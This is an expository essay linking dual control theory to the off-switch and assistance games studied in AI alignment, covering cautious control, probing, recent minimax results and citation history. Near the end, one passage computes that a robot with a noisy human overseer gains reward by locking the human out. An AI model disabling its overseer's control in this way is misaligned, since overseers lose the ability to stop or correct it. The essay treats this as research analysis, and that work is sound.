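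The alternative is to compute $V$ numerically on a grid of hyperstates. This is manageable when the hyperstate has three numbers. But a plant with three state variables and six unknown coefficients has a hyperstate of 30 numbers: three states, six estimates, and 21 variances and covariances. With ten grid values for each, the grid would have $10^{30}$ points. *Adaptive Dual Control Methods* (Wittenmark, 1995) surveys the many suboptimal controllers that engineers have developed instead.

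### The turn-off phenomenon

The easiest suboptimal controller applies the cautious rule at every step and updates its belief as it goes. Ritschel calls its learning "accidental" because the rule isn't designed to produce it. In the example with $P = 1$, the cautious input of −0.4 cuts the variance only to 0.86, while the certainty-equivalent input of −2 would cut it to 0.2.

If the gain is constant, this may only slow learning. If the gain drifts, uncertainty grows again between measurements. Suppose drift adds 0.3 to the variance $P$ at every step, while $y$ and $\hat b$ stay at 1 and 0.5. Then $P$ rises from 1 to 1.16, 1.31 and 1.46, and the cautious input shrinks from −0.4 to −0.35, −0.32 and −0.29. A smaller input reveals less about the gain, so uncertainty grows and the controller reduces the input further. Control engineers call this the turn-off phenomenon, the subject of Wittenmark's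 *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control* (1971).

By the two formulas, a cautious input can remove at most $\hat b^2y^2$ from the variance in one step. The limit here is 0.25, so a drift of 0.3 always adds more variance than the input can remove. A larger error raises the limit, so the controller may start acting again once its output is far enough off target. Ritschel recommends cautious control where the parameters are constant or nearly so, and advises against it in general for plants that vary with time.

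With $\hat b = 0$ the controller turns off, even without drift. The gain is as likely to be positive as negative, so any input adds variance without bringing the expected output closer to the target. The cautious input is therefore zero, and the controller learns nothing from it. But suppose that $y = 1$ and $P = 1$, and that the noise is negligible. An input of 0.1 raises the expected squared output on the next step from 1 to 1.01, but it reveals $b$ exactly, and the controller can then bring the output to zero. A cautious controller would leave it at 1 indefinitely. Probing means choosing an input like this, which makes the expected result worse on the next step but improves later ones through what the controller learns.

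### Bar-Shalom and Tse's experiment

Bar-Shalom and Tse wanted a controller that would probe when worthwhile, without solving the full Bellman equation. They distinguish feedback controllers, which use past measurements, from closed-loop controllers, which also account for future measurements. The values of those future measurements are unknown, but a closed-loop controller can compute how uncertain its estimates will be after receiving them.

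For each candidate input, their algorithm computes a nominal trajectory, the course the plant would take if the current estimates were right and there were no noise. It then expands the future cost to second order around that trajectory, which gives a sum of three terms, $J = J_D + J_C + J_P$.

The deterministic term $J_D$ is the cost along the nominal trajectory. The caution term $J_C$ covers present uncertainty and later noise. The input cannot reduce these, but it changes how much they add to the cost. For example, a large input amplifies the effect of an uncertain gain. The probing term $J_P$ covers the uncertainty that will remain when the controller makes its later decisions. A more informative input can reduce this uncertainty. The algorithm searches for the input that minimizes the sum of the three terms. A 20-period problem with three state variables and six unknown parameters, which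 would need $10^{30}$ grid points, took about 45 seconds on a Univac 1108.

They tested the controller on a problem with only two periods,

$$x(k+1) = a\,x(k) + b\,u(k) + c + v(k), \qquad x(0) = 0.$$

The controller knows $a$ and the constant push $c$, but has only a prior on the gain $b$, with variance 0.5. The cost is half the weighted sum of the squared states and squared inputs. Because the best first input has no formula, Bar-Shalom and Tse found it by simulation. In each run, they drew a gain and a noise value at random, applied a first input, updated the estimate, and applied the best second input, which is cautious. They averaged the cost over 10,000 runs for each value of the first input, using the same random numbers for every value so that luck would not distort the comparison.

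In Case I, $J_D$ is smallest at the certainty-equivalent input of 2.53. $J_C$ rises steeply with the input and $J_P$ falls gently, so the sum of the three is smallest at 1.33. The best input in the simulations was 1.63.

The cautious rule here accounts for current uncertainty but plans as if no more measurements will arrive. The rules of MacRae and Chow are two other learning algorithms from the same period. The average costs in all seven cases follow.

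| Case | Certainty equivalence | Cautious | MacRae | Chow | Bar-Shalom and Tse's dual controller | Best first input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 18.158 | 17.239 | 17.246 | 17.396 | 17.350 | 17.230 |
| II | 17.178 | 12.533 | 12.530 | 13.100 | 12.652 | 12.497 |
| III | 18.474 | 14.554 | 14.633 | 14.550 | 15.070 | 14.538 |
| IV | 24.10 | 24.10 | 24.10 | 24.10 | 18.70 | 17.60 |
| V | 2.114 | 1.889 | 1.888 | 1.921 | 1.933 | 1.881 |
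| VI | 1.563 | 1.414 | 1.411 | 1.467 | 1.422 | 1.411 |
| VII | 0.656 | 0.633 | 0.680 | 0.659 | 0.681 | 0.605 |

In Case IV the estimated gain is zero. The other four rules apply no first input, so they learn nothing about $b$ and have no basis for choosing a second. The constant push of 3.5 carries the state to about 3.5 and then to about 5.95. The dual controller applies a first input of 2.40, more than the ideal 1.67, but still saves 5.40 of the 6.50 possible from probing.

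The other six cases support the dual controller much less. Bar-Shalom and Tse report that caution outweighed probing in all of them. The dual controller had the highest cost of the three learning rules in Cases III, V and VII, though by only 0.001 in Case VII, where it also did worse than certainty equivalence. The cautious rule, which never probes, came within half a percent of the lowest cost in five of the seven cases. Bar-Shalom and Tse's explanation is that two periods leave little time to benefit from learning, and that outside Case IV the controller learned about $b$ from its ordinary inputs anyway.

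Case VII suggests that the approximation was also at fault. The first period's state carries no cost there, so a probing input does little immediate harm. The best first input was 0.85, but the dual controller chose 0.08, below both the certainty-equivalent rule's 0.34 and the cautious rule's 0.49. In the controller's own estimate of the cost, caution outweighed the value of learning, but a larger, more informative input did better in the simulations. An approximate dual controller can do worse on average than the other rules, whereas an exact one could not, because it could always copy them.

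### Passive and active learning

Certainty-equivalent and cautious controllers learn passively, from whatever data their ordinary inputs produce, while a dual controller learns actively, by choosing inputs partly for the information they will produce. A passive learner may learn quickly when noise or changing targets keep the plant moving, but when they don't, it won't change its inputs to get more informative data.

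Engineers build active learning into a controller in two ways. In implicit dual control, they approximate the Bellman equation, and probing results from the minimisation, as in Bar-Shalom and Tse's work. In explicit dual control, they add something that makes the controller explore. Ritschel's examples include a minimum size for the input, a limit on the uncertainty, a random test signal, and a bonus in the cost function for reducing uncertainty.

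One such bonus gives a formula that covers caution and probing together. For the plant with unknown gain, Ritschel's version reduces to

$$u = -\frac{\hat b\,y}{\hat b^2 - \rho P},$$

where the designer chooses $\rho$. Setting $\rho = -1$ gives the cautious rule and $\rho = 0$ gives certainty equivalence, while a positive $\rho$ gives a larger input than either. With $y = 1$, $\hat b = 0.5$ and $P = 0.25$, raising $\rho$ from −1 to 0 to 0.5 changes the input from −1 to −2 to −4. The formula is cheap to use, but nothing in it says what $\rho$ should be. If $\hat b = 0$ it returns zero whatever the designer chooses, so this bonus would not have helped in Case IV. A random test signal would.

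Both approaches are still in use. *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* (2026) adds an exploration bonus to the control of linear systems with quadratic costs. The bonus directs exploration towards what is uncertain, whereas random noise would explore in every direction. The controller remains easy to compute. The paper notes that in this setting even a nearly optimal controller may not generate enough data to identify the parameters that the optimal one depends on.

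*Real-Time Auto-Optimization in Unknown Environments via Structure-Exploiting Dual Control* (2026) gives an implicit example. Its controller steers towards the best operating point, whose location is unknown. The expected squared distance to that point is the squared distance to its predicted location plus the variance of the prediction. Minimising this sum favours reducing uncertainty, so the designer need not add a separate bonus for learning.

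### Exact and minimax results of 2025 and 2026

Recent work has solved some dual control problems exactly or proved guarantees for them. Some of this work keeps a probabilistic belief and simplifies the plant. The rest takes a minimax approach, in which the controller minimises the worst cost that an adversary can cause by choosing the unknown parameters and the disturbances.

Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, ask when a controller may safely ignore the value of learning. Bar-Shalom and Tse argued in 1974 that, for the problems they considered, certainty equivalence is optimal if and only if inputs have no dual effect. Derpich and Yüksel later found an error in the "only if" half and gave a counterexample. Wang and colleagues study the observation $y = \theta u + e$, where any non-zero input reduces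 uncertainty about $\theta$. They show that certainty equivalence can still be optimal at a given step if this reduction does not change the expected future cost.

Let $m$ and $P$ be the mean and variance of the belief about $\theta$, and suppose that the future cost is $m^2 + \lambda P$. An observation lowers $P$, but it also moves $m$ at random, and the movement raises the average of $m^2$ by exactly the amount that $P$ falls. With $\lambda = 1$ the two changes cancel and information is worth nothing. With $\lambda = 2$ learning lowers the expected cost, and with $\lambda = 0$ it raises it. For smooth cost functions $J(m,P)$ in general, the cancellation occurs everywhere exactly when

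$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial P} = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\partial^2 J}{\partial m^2},$$

which is a form of the heat equation. Under mild conditions its solutions are the functions for which the future cost equals the average, over the belief, of the cost with $\theta$ known. So certainty equivalence is safe when ignorance adds nothing to the expected future cost. The theorem covers a single step of the Bellman recursion and does not solve the whole problem.

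A companion paper, *Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson, 2026), considers an infinite horizon with discounted costs and replaces the Gaussian randomness in the belief update with a discrete variable of the same mean and variance. It proves that the Bellman equation for this substitute problem has a unique solution within a suitable class of functions, and that applying the equation repeatedly converges to it. In the paper's numerical example, the certainty-equivalent input is $u = m$. The optimal policy stays close to this input except where $m$ is near zero and $P$ is large, which is the region where cautious controllers turn off. There, the optimal policy applies a larger input.

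It can also be optimal never to learn. In the simplest problem of *Sharp Critical Minimax Laws and No-Learning Thresholds in Continuous-Time Adaptive Control* (Jia, 2026), the ideal action is $-h$, where $h$ is an unknown number between $-H$ and $H$. The controller sees a noisy signal that drifts at a rate of $h$ times the controller's action, and its loss accumulates at a rate of half the squared distance between its action and $-h$. If it does nothing for a time $T$, it learns nothing and its total loss is at most $TH^2/2$. Jia proves that doing nothing minimizes the worst-case loss exactly when $H^4T \le 1/2$. The threshold is $H \approx 0.84$ for $T = 1$ and about 0.42 for $T = 16$, because a longer task gives the controller more time to use what it learns. Just above the threshold, the benefit of learning is tiny. For $T = 1$, it grows in proportion to $\delta^4\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}$,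 where $\delta = \sqrt2H^2 - 1$. Economists had already described situations in which not experimenting is best, and Jia's result gives an exact boundary for this problem.

In minimax problems with an input of unknown sign, the controller may have to act at random. Rantzer (2025), in *On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems*, solves the Bellman equation for

$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t,$$

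where $A$ is an unknown matrix that changes the length of every vector by a known factor $\alpha$, and $B$ is either the identity matrix or its negative. Inputs cost nothing. The aim is to limit $\gamma$, the factor by which disturbances can be amplified into errors, and the smallest value that any controller can guarantee is $\alpha + \sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$. Glenn Vinnicombe had conjectured this for the one-dimensional case in 2004.

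Once the data favour one model strongly enough, the optimal policy is certainty equivalence. Until then, the input has a random part. In one dimension, with no evidence about the sign of $B$, the controller can in effect toss a coin to choose a direction and push with strength $\alpha|x|$. Ignoring disturbances, the expected squared error is then $2\alpha^2x^2$ whichever sign $B$ has, while a predictable push of the same strength could give a squared error of $4\alpha^2x^2$. As evidence accumulates, the coin becomes biased, until the random part disappears.

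*Minimax Optimal Adaptive Control for Systems on Cones* (Rantzer, 2025) places this result in a wider class of problems and states the conditions under which a worst-case guarantee is achievable. The proof relies on von Neumann's minimax theorem, which applies here only because the inputs can be random.

*Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) allows uncertainty about more than the sign. The controller knows $A$ and has a single input, but $B$ can be any vector in a bounded set. The paper solves a Bellman inequality, which guarantees a limit on the amplification but does not show that this limit is the lowest possible. In a simulated unstable system that starts close to its stable direction, the controller does nothing for three steps because exploration is not yet worthwhile. It then randomises its input for one step, learns $B$ quickly, and does not need to probe again.

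Ho (2026), in *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal*, reaches the opposite conclusion about probing. The plant is $x_{t+1} = a x_t + u_t + w_t$, starting at zero, with disturbances no larger than 1 in magnitude. The controller is given the input gain, which is 1, but only a range for $a$, from $-\Delta$ to $\Delta$. It must minimize the largest value that $|x|$ ever reaches. Ho proves that the lowest bound it can guarantee is exactly $1+\Delta$, for every positive $\Delta$.

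The optimal controller tracks the interval of values of $a$ that fit the data and acts as if $a$ were its midpoint. In the worst case, a disturbance first moves the state from 0 to 1, which reveals nothing about $a$ because $a$ was multiplying zero. The midpoint is still 0, so the controller applies no input, and the state can reach $1+\Delta$ on the next step. This is possible only if $a = \Delta$, so reaching it determines $a$ exactly. A deliberate probe would make the worst case worse, because the unknown $a$ could amplify the probe one step before the controller could use the information. Policies that explore for a while and then fix their gain permanently also do badly. When $\Delta \ge 1$, their worst peak exceeds 1 by at least twice as much as the optimal controller's does.

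Ho's controller can rely on passive learning because disturbances move the state, and any movement away from zero gives information about $a$. But a controller cannot learn $B$, the effect of an input, without using the input, as Rantzer points out in the single-input paper.

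## Is the off-switch game a dual control problem?

A controller that does not know its input gain learns nothing about it until it applies an input. Similarly, the robot in the off-switch game gets evidence about $U$ only by deferring, since its belief does not change if it acts at once or switches itself off. In control terms, $U$ is a hidden constant and the robot's three options are the possible inputs.

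### Translating the terms

| Off-switch game | Dual control |
|---|---|
| Reward parameter $U$: how good the action is for the human | Plant parameter $b$: how far one unit of input moves the output |
| State of the world, such as the pile on the desk | Output $y$ |
| Robot's belief about $U$, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ | Belief part of the hyperstate, $\hat b$ and $P$ |
| Human's reply, to allow or to stop | Measurement |
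| Her tendency to make mistakes, $\beta$ | Variance of the measurement noise |
| Deferring | Probing |
| Acting at once or switching off | Inputs that reveal nothing about the parameter |
| Expected payoff, to maximise | Expected cost, to minimise |

*Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) applies dual control to a robot that is unsure of a person's hidden state. By its definition, an input has a dual effect if it can change the variance or a higher central moment of a hidden number, or the entropy (uncertainty in bits) of a hidden category. A tidying robot that is 70% sure the pile is rubbish has an entropy of 0.88 bits, and a rational owner's reply reduces this to zero. If the robot instead has a normal belief about $U$ with mean 1 and standard deviation 2, the variance falls from 4 to about 1.9 when she allows the action and to about 1.1 when she stops it. Of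 the robot's three moves, therefore, only deferring has a dual effect.

Klenske and Hennig point out that a controller with only one step left never probes, because it has no later choice for the information to improve. The robot in the off-switch game also has only one move, but deferring can still count as probing because a later choice follows, when the human decides in the robot's place whether to go ahead.

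### From two players to one

The off-switch game is a special case of the assistance game. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define such a game by:

- a set $S$ of world states;
- a set of actions for the human, $A^H$, and another for the robot, $A^R$;
- the probability $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$ of each next state;
- a set $\Theta$ of possible reward parameters, and a reward function $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$;
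- a prior over the first state and $\theta$;
- a discount factor $\gamma$, which makes later rewards count for less.

Chance draws the first state and $\theta$ from the prior. $\theta$ then stays fixed, and only the human sees it. At every step, both players see the state, choose their actions and observe each other's actions. Both receive the same reward. In the off-switch game $\theta$ is $U$, but it can be much richer. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), it can be any information that encodes the shared goal, such as a set of tests that a program must pass, and the paper's environment has about $10^{400}$ possible values of $\theta$.

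Planning for two players who know different things is usually much harder than planning for one. In an assistance game, though, the only difference is that the human knows $\theta$ and the robot doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to replace the two players with one imaginary coordinator, who sees everything both players see but not $\theta$. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a decision rule that lists an action for each value of $\theta$. The human then takes the action listed for the true value.

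Their Theorem 1 shows that the coordinator faces a partially observable Markov decision process with $|S| \cdot |\Theta|$ hidden states, one for each pair $(s,\theta)$. For any pair of policies in the original game, the coordinator has a policy that earns the same total reward. At least one optimal pair of policies therefore depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about $\theta$. The pair $(s,\theta)$ corresponds to Feldbaum's enlarged state, which combined the plant's condition with its unknown constant, and the state together with the belief corresponds to the hyperstate.

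For the tidying robot, $\theta$ has two values and the owner has two actions, so she could follow any of four rules: always allow, always stop, allow only if the pile is rubbish, or allow only if it is notes. Combined with the robot's three moves, these give the coordinator 12 options. The best is for the robot to defer and the owner to allow only if the pile is rubbish. Its value is 2.8, the same as that of deferring to a rational owner.

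The number of options, $|A^H|^{|\Theta|}\,|A^R|$, grows exponentially with the number of values of $\theta$. Five human actions and ten values of $\theta$ give almost ten million decision rules for the human. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) avoids listing them. Because the human knows everything relevant, its algorithm can compute her best response to each possible robot plan directly, so it searches only over the robot's actions. The paper proves that the result is still optimal. The method also works for a human who makes mistakes, as long as her probability of choosing each action depends on how much it is worth given the robot's plan.

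The basic off-switch game needs no coordinator if the human follows a fixed rule $\pi(U)$. Malik and colleagues note that a robot can treat a person as part of its environment when her behaviour depends only on the state and $\theta$. Formally, she is then a sensor whose readings depend on the hidden quantity.

### Acting on the mean reward

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also study a version of the game with two phases. In the first, human and robot take turns and the robot learns about $\theta$. In the second, the robot works alone and receives no more evidence. They prove in Theorem 2 that the robot's best policy in the second phase is the one that would be best if $\theta$ equaled its mean under the robot's belief.

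They adapt this from Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, whose proof needs only a little algebra. Suppose that rewards depend on the state, and write them as a vector $\mathbf{R}$. The values of a fixed policy $\pi$ are then

$$\mathbf{V}^\pi = (I - \gamma T^\pi)^{-1}\mathbf{R},$$

where $T^\pi$ contains the transition probabilities under that policy. The matrix does not depend on the rewards. The value of starting in a given state is therefore a weighted sum $w \cdot \mathbf{R}$, whose weights are the expected discounted numbers of visits to each state. Taking the average over the belief gives $E[w \cdot \mathbf{R}] = w \cdot E[\mathbf{R}]$. This holds for every policy, so the policy with the highest average value is the best one for the average reward function.

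With $\theta$ as the unknown quantity, this meets the standard definition of certainty equivalence, which Derpich and Yüksel restate in *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited* (2022).

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the example of an office that needs paperclips and staples. If the human or the robot makes $p$ paperclips and $q$ staples, the reward is $\theta p + (1-\theta)q$, where $\theta$ lies between 0 and 1 and the robot at first considers every value equally likely. The human first makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

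Suppose the robot expects her to make two staples if $\theta$ is below 1/3, one of each if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips if it is higher. She makes two staples. The robot's belief is now uniform between 0 and 1/3, with mean 1/6, so it acts as though $\theta$ were 1/6:

| Robot makes | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| 90 staples | $90 \times 5/6 = 75$ |
| 50 of each | 50 |
| 90 paperclips | $90 \times 1/6 = 15$ |

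The robot makes 90 staples. It would make the same choice and expect the same reward under any other belief with the same mean, such as a 5/6 chance that the human cares only about staples and a 1/6 chance that she cares only about paperclips.

The value of asking her first differs greatly between the two beliefs. Making 90 staples is best for every $\theta$ below 4/9, so under the first belief no answer could change the robot's plan, and asking is worth nothing. Under the second belief, her answer would let the robot make 90 of whichever item she wants, raising the expected reward from 75 to 90. The spread of a belief can therefore make a large difference to whether learning is worthwhile, even though it has no effect on what the robot does when it can learn nothing more.

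### Why deference is not caution

In dual control, caution arises even on the last step. The cost squares a quantity that contains the unknown gain, which adds the variance penalty $Pu^2$ to the expected cost.

When the reward is linear in the unknown parameter, the expected reward of an action depends on the parameter's mean but not its variance. Suppose a robot chooses how much effort $u$ to put into a task, and that effort is worth $\theta u - u^2/2$ to the human. The expected value under the robot's belief is $\hat\theta u - u^2/2$, where $\hat\theta$ is the mean of $\theta$, so the best effort is $u = \hat\theta$. If the mean is 1, the robot chooses $u = 1$ whether the variance is 0.01 or 100.

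The contrast depends on how the unknown enters the payoff, not on whether it is a fact about a machine or a person. If the reward were $-(y+\theta u)^2$, the average reward would again include the variance of $\theta$, and the robot would be cautious. Acting on the average reward function would still be right, but putting the average $\theta$ into the reward function would not. This complication can't arise in the off-switch game, because $U$ is the payoff itself. A robot that gave extra weight to bad outcomes could also be cautious, but the robots in these models are risk-neutral, meaning they maximise the average payoff.

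If a risk-neutral robot in the off-switch game could learn nothing more, it would ignore the variance of its belief. With a mean of 1, it would go ahead rather than take the cautious option of switching itself off, however large the standard deviation.

Deferring differs from caution. If a fair coin replaces the human, the robot is as uncertain as before but no longer has a reason to defer, whereas a cautious controller reduces its input even when no further measurement will arrive. Greater uncertainty makes a cautious input smaller, but with a rational human, doubling the standard deviation from 2 to 4 raises the incentive to defer from 0.396 to 1.145. Deferring can also lead to more action, since a robot that would otherwise switch itself off may get permission to act.

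Deference in the off-switch game is therefore a form of probing. Unlike most probing, it sacrifices nothing when the human is rational. Feldbaum's conflict between learning and immediate performance arises only when asking the human sacrifices some reward.

### One question for many periods

Suppose the same decision, with the same $U$, comes up in each of $N$ periods. The robot's belief about $U$ is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 2, the human is rational, and each question reduces the payoff by $c$. The robot never observes how much an outcome was worth to the human.

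If it never asks, it acts every time and expects $N$ in total. If it asks in the first period, it learns the sign of $U$ and can use the answer from then on, acting every time or never. This gives an expected total of $1.396N - c$. Asking is therefore worth

$$0.396N - c.$$

If the penalty for asking is 1, the robot needs at least three periods for the question to be worthwhile. If the penalty is 10, it needs at least 26. The robot loses 0.396 for each period it waits before asking, so it should ask immediately or not at all. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no final period, the total benefit of asking is 3.96, and the robot asks only if the penalty is smaller than that.

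A second question about the same action has no value, because the robot's decision depends only on whether the action's value is positive or negative, and the first answer reveals that. After a "yes", the variance of the robot's belief is still about 1.9, so it remains quite unsure how good the action is, but it acts in all the remaining periods without consulting the human again.

The calculation changes if she makes mistakes. Suppose she is noisily rational with $\beta = 1$ and her errors on separate occasions are independent. After a "yes", one more question is still worth nothing, since a "no" would leave the mean of the belief at about 0.4 and the robot would continue. After a "no", however, one more question is worth about 0.16 for each remaining period, because a "yes" would lead the robot to act after all. If the penalty for asking is small enough, the robot accepts a first "yes"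 but asks again after a first "no", because its initial belief favoured the action.

Tong analyses a repeated oversight game in which each round brings a new situation that doesn't depend on earlier play. This removes the physical dynamics, but the players' beliefs still carry over between rounds, and their actions influence those beliefs. The best policy therefore depends on the current situation and the shared belief, much as a dual controller's depends on the hyperstate. When the robot goes ahead without asking, it learns nothing about the human's reward function, so its belief about her may stay the same for as long as it keeps acting. In this respect it resembles a cautious controller that has turned off, although the robot is still acting.

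### Where the translation fails

Unlike a thermometer, a person may adjust the signal she gives to what the controller will do with it. In the office example, a human with $\theta = 0.49$ slightly prefers staples. If she considered only her own two items, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. But the robot would respond to two staples by making 90 more staples, worth 45.9 to her, and to one of each by making 50 of each, worth 50. She therefore gives up 0.02 to gain 4.1. Her total is $92(1-\theta)$ if she makes two staples, $92\theta$ if she makes two paperclips, and 51 if she makes one of each, so in equilibrium she makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92.

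Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested this kind of teaching in a simulated navigation task with 500 random reward functions. The robot learned less and performed worse when the demonstrator went straight to the best spot than when the demonstrator also visited other good areas. A human who plans around the robot's belief is no longer a fixed sensor, and the coordinator argument applies to her only if both players follow an agreed plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call programming both players in this way clearly infeasible.

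Teaching matters little for shutdown in the basic game, because the human's reply ends the interaction and a rational human has no reason to give a wrong answer. It matters more when one reply also affects how the robot handles other decisions. For example, an owner might stop the robot from discarding a worthless pile so that it learns to leave her desk alone, but the robot might wrongly conclude that the pile was valuable.

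The robot can also teach the human. In Tong's warehouse, a question can warn the operator of a hazard. If she heeds the warning immediately, asking is worthwhile when the robot assigns a probability above about 12% to her being the sort of person who would want the grab stopped. If she starts heeding it only from the next round, the first question brings no immediate benefit, so the threshold rises to about 13% with a discount factor of 0.9. Above that threshold, always asking when there is a hazard still beats never asking. The robot gives up some reward to change what the human believes, which has no counterpart in steering a furnace.

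A more important difference for shutdown is that the robot never measures the reward. A controller can calculate the cost from the plant's output, but the robot can see only that the pile is gone, not how much that was worth to the owner. In most cases, Bar-Shalom and Tse's controllers learned about the gain because their ordinary inputs moved the plant. A robot in an assistance game can't learn about $U$ this way, so it depends on the human for that information.

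Suppose the robot could measure the reward. In the $N$-period example, it could act once, see exactly how good the result was, and then decide about the other periods by itself. Its expected reward would be $1 + 1.396(N-1)$, compared with $1.396N - c$ if it asked first. The advantage of asking shrinks to $0.396 - c$, however many periods there are. If $c = 1$, the robot should experiment on the human rather than ask, even with 100 periods ahead of it.

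Models differ in whether the robot observes rewards. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019), the robot sees which options a person chooses but not the rewards, and the person is still discovering what she likes. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), both players receive the reward in every round, and the human's preferences can change over time. The second robot can learn from rewards without relying on the human's decisions, so it has less reason to consult her.

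The translation also treats the human's reply as a measurement, but the reply is a decision too, as in Neth's hotel example. With the same normal belief and $\beta = 4$, the average of $U$ would still be about 0.5 after a "no", so a robot free to choose would go ahead whatever she answered. Her reply would therefore have zero value as information, and the whole loss of 0.208 from deferring comes from letting her decide.

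In the off-switch game, who should decide depends on who knows more. Garber and colleagues prove that if the human is better informed, some optimal pair of policies has the robot always defer to her. They also prove that if the robot's observations make hers redundant, some optimal pair has it never defer. Dual control has no similar result, because the controller makes every decision. This difference matters most for shutdown, since the off switch is useful only if the human can act on what she knows.

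Standard dual control also gives the controller no way to disconnect its supervisor. The controller's inputs act on the plant, it keeps receiving measurements, and the equations leave out the engineer who can cut the power. An ideal controller would gain nothing from an added input that unplugs a sensor, since free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. The option to disconnect becomes dangerous when the same channel carries both information and commands. With $\beta = 4$, the robot gains 0.208 by locking the human out, but it would gain nothing by unplugging a sensor that gave identical replies.

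## Has dual control been used for robots that must learn what people want?

The off-switch papers rely on ideas that control engineers developed half a century earlier, such as treating a belief as part of the state and choosing actions for what they reveal. A control engineer might therefore criticize this work as a reinvention of dual control, and the citation record partly supports that criticism. Roboticists later applied dual control to people, but they used it to predict how other drivers would behave and did not study when a robot should defer.

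### What the off-switch papers cite

The 2016 paper on assistance games by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues has 26 references and the off-switch paper has 13, but none concerns dual control. Both papers cite *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014), which models an assistant that cannot see its user's goal. Both also cite economists on the principal–agent problem, in which an employer designs pay so that an employee with other desires will still serve the firm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot can be misaligned without having desires of its own, because nobody managed to write down the right reward function.

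The assistance-game paper borrowed one result from control theory. The imaginary coordinator that turns a two-player game into a one-player problem comes from a 2013 article by Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis in *IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control*. They studied decentralised control, in which several controllers observe different things and must act as a team, whereas Feldbaum had studied a single controller.

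*The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021), the dissertation that collects this research, has 181 references, again none on dual control. It does cite work from other fields on the same conflict between learning and performance, including John Gittins's 1979 paper on bandit problems, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts, and Smallwood and Sondik's 1973 paper on partially observable Markov processes. The mathematics seems to have reached the off-switch papers through statistics, operations research and AI. The missing citations show that the authors did not present their work as building on Feldbaum's, but not whether they knew of it.

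### An earlier model of assistance

Fern and his co-authors deserve more credit than Feldbaum for the basic model. *AssistanceZero*, a 2025 paper on solving assistance games, credits them with introducing such games. In their hidden-goal Markov decision process, a user picks a goal, such as a folder to open, and the assistant sees the user's actions but not the goal. User and assistant take turns, and rewards are defined from the user's point of view. The hidden state combines the world's condition and the goal, as in the later assistance game.

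Fern and colleagues proved that finding the best assistant is PSPACE-complete even if every action has a predictable effect. In the worst case, the problem is as hard as planning for partially observable problems in general, although the user's goal is the only hidden part and never changes during the task. In the hard cases, the user's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late for the assistant to help.

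They therefore also studied an easier problem, in which the assistant offers one helpful action at each step. If the user was going to take that action anyway, both gain a bonus of 1. Otherwise the user carries on and nobody loses anything. A policy of always offering the most likely action, without planning ahead, does nearly as well as possible. Its expected loss, compared with an assistant that knows the goal, is at most the entropy of the goal distribution. With 1,024 equally likely folders, the entropy is 10 bits, so the assistant misses at most 10 bonuses on average.

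The reason is easiest to see when each goal determines the user's action at each step. If the assistant guesses wrong, the user has taken an action that had a probability of at most one half, which rules out goals that held at least half of the remaining probability. The user would have taken that action whatever the assistant offered, so the assistant's choice has no dual effect and there is no reason to probe.

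The user in this model follows a fixed policy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues present their main departure as treating the human as a player who chooses, which explains why she might teach the robot. That is very important for assistance games in general but less so for the basic off-switch game, where a fixed rule $\pi(U)$ is enough to derive the deference incentive. The off-switch game's larger novelty is the question of whether a robot that can prevent the human from overruling it would do so, whereas Fern and colleagues assume in the easier problem that the user can ignore the assistant.

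### Letting the human act in order to learn

One chapter of the dissertation comes close to dual control without using the name. It extends the assistive bandit, in which the human is still learning what she likes. In one version, the robot moves first in each round and either picks an option itself or lets her pick. Letting her pick is the only way the robot can learn from her choices, but she may pick a worse option than the robot could have. Hadfield-Menell describes this as a conflict between exploration and exploitation, similar to the one in Feldbaum's dual control.

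The robot learned policies with three stages. It first tried the options evenly so the human could learn how good each one was. It then let her choose and watched. In the remaining rounds, it picked the option she seemed to prefer. When the robot assumed that she already knew the best option, it skipped the first stage. The robot's early choices are experiments, but only the human sees the results, so the robot must learn about them by watching what she chooses.

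The dissertation also proves a lower limit on how informative the person's choices must be. If there are $K$ options and the robot is to pick a wrong one with probability at most $f$, her choices must carry at least $(1-f)\log_2 K - 1$ bits of information about which is best, however the robot infers her preferences. With eight options and an error rate of 10%, that is 1.7 bits.

### A car that tests other drivers

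*Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, October 2016) describes a robot that acts on purpose to learn about a person. It appeared a few months after the assistance-game paper, and Anca Dragan was an author of both. Most earlier systems estimated a person's goals or habits just by watching. The new method also uses the person's reactions to what the robot does. For instance, an autonomous car might nudge into a human driver's lane to test the driver's style. An attentive driver will probably respond differently from a distracted one, whereas both may look the same while the car keeps its distance.

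The method performed significantly better than passive estimation in simulation and in a study with human participants. The later journal version, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (2018), explains why this matters for driving. A car that treats other vehicles as moving obstacles can stay safe by keeping out of their way, but it becomes defensive and hard for others to understand.

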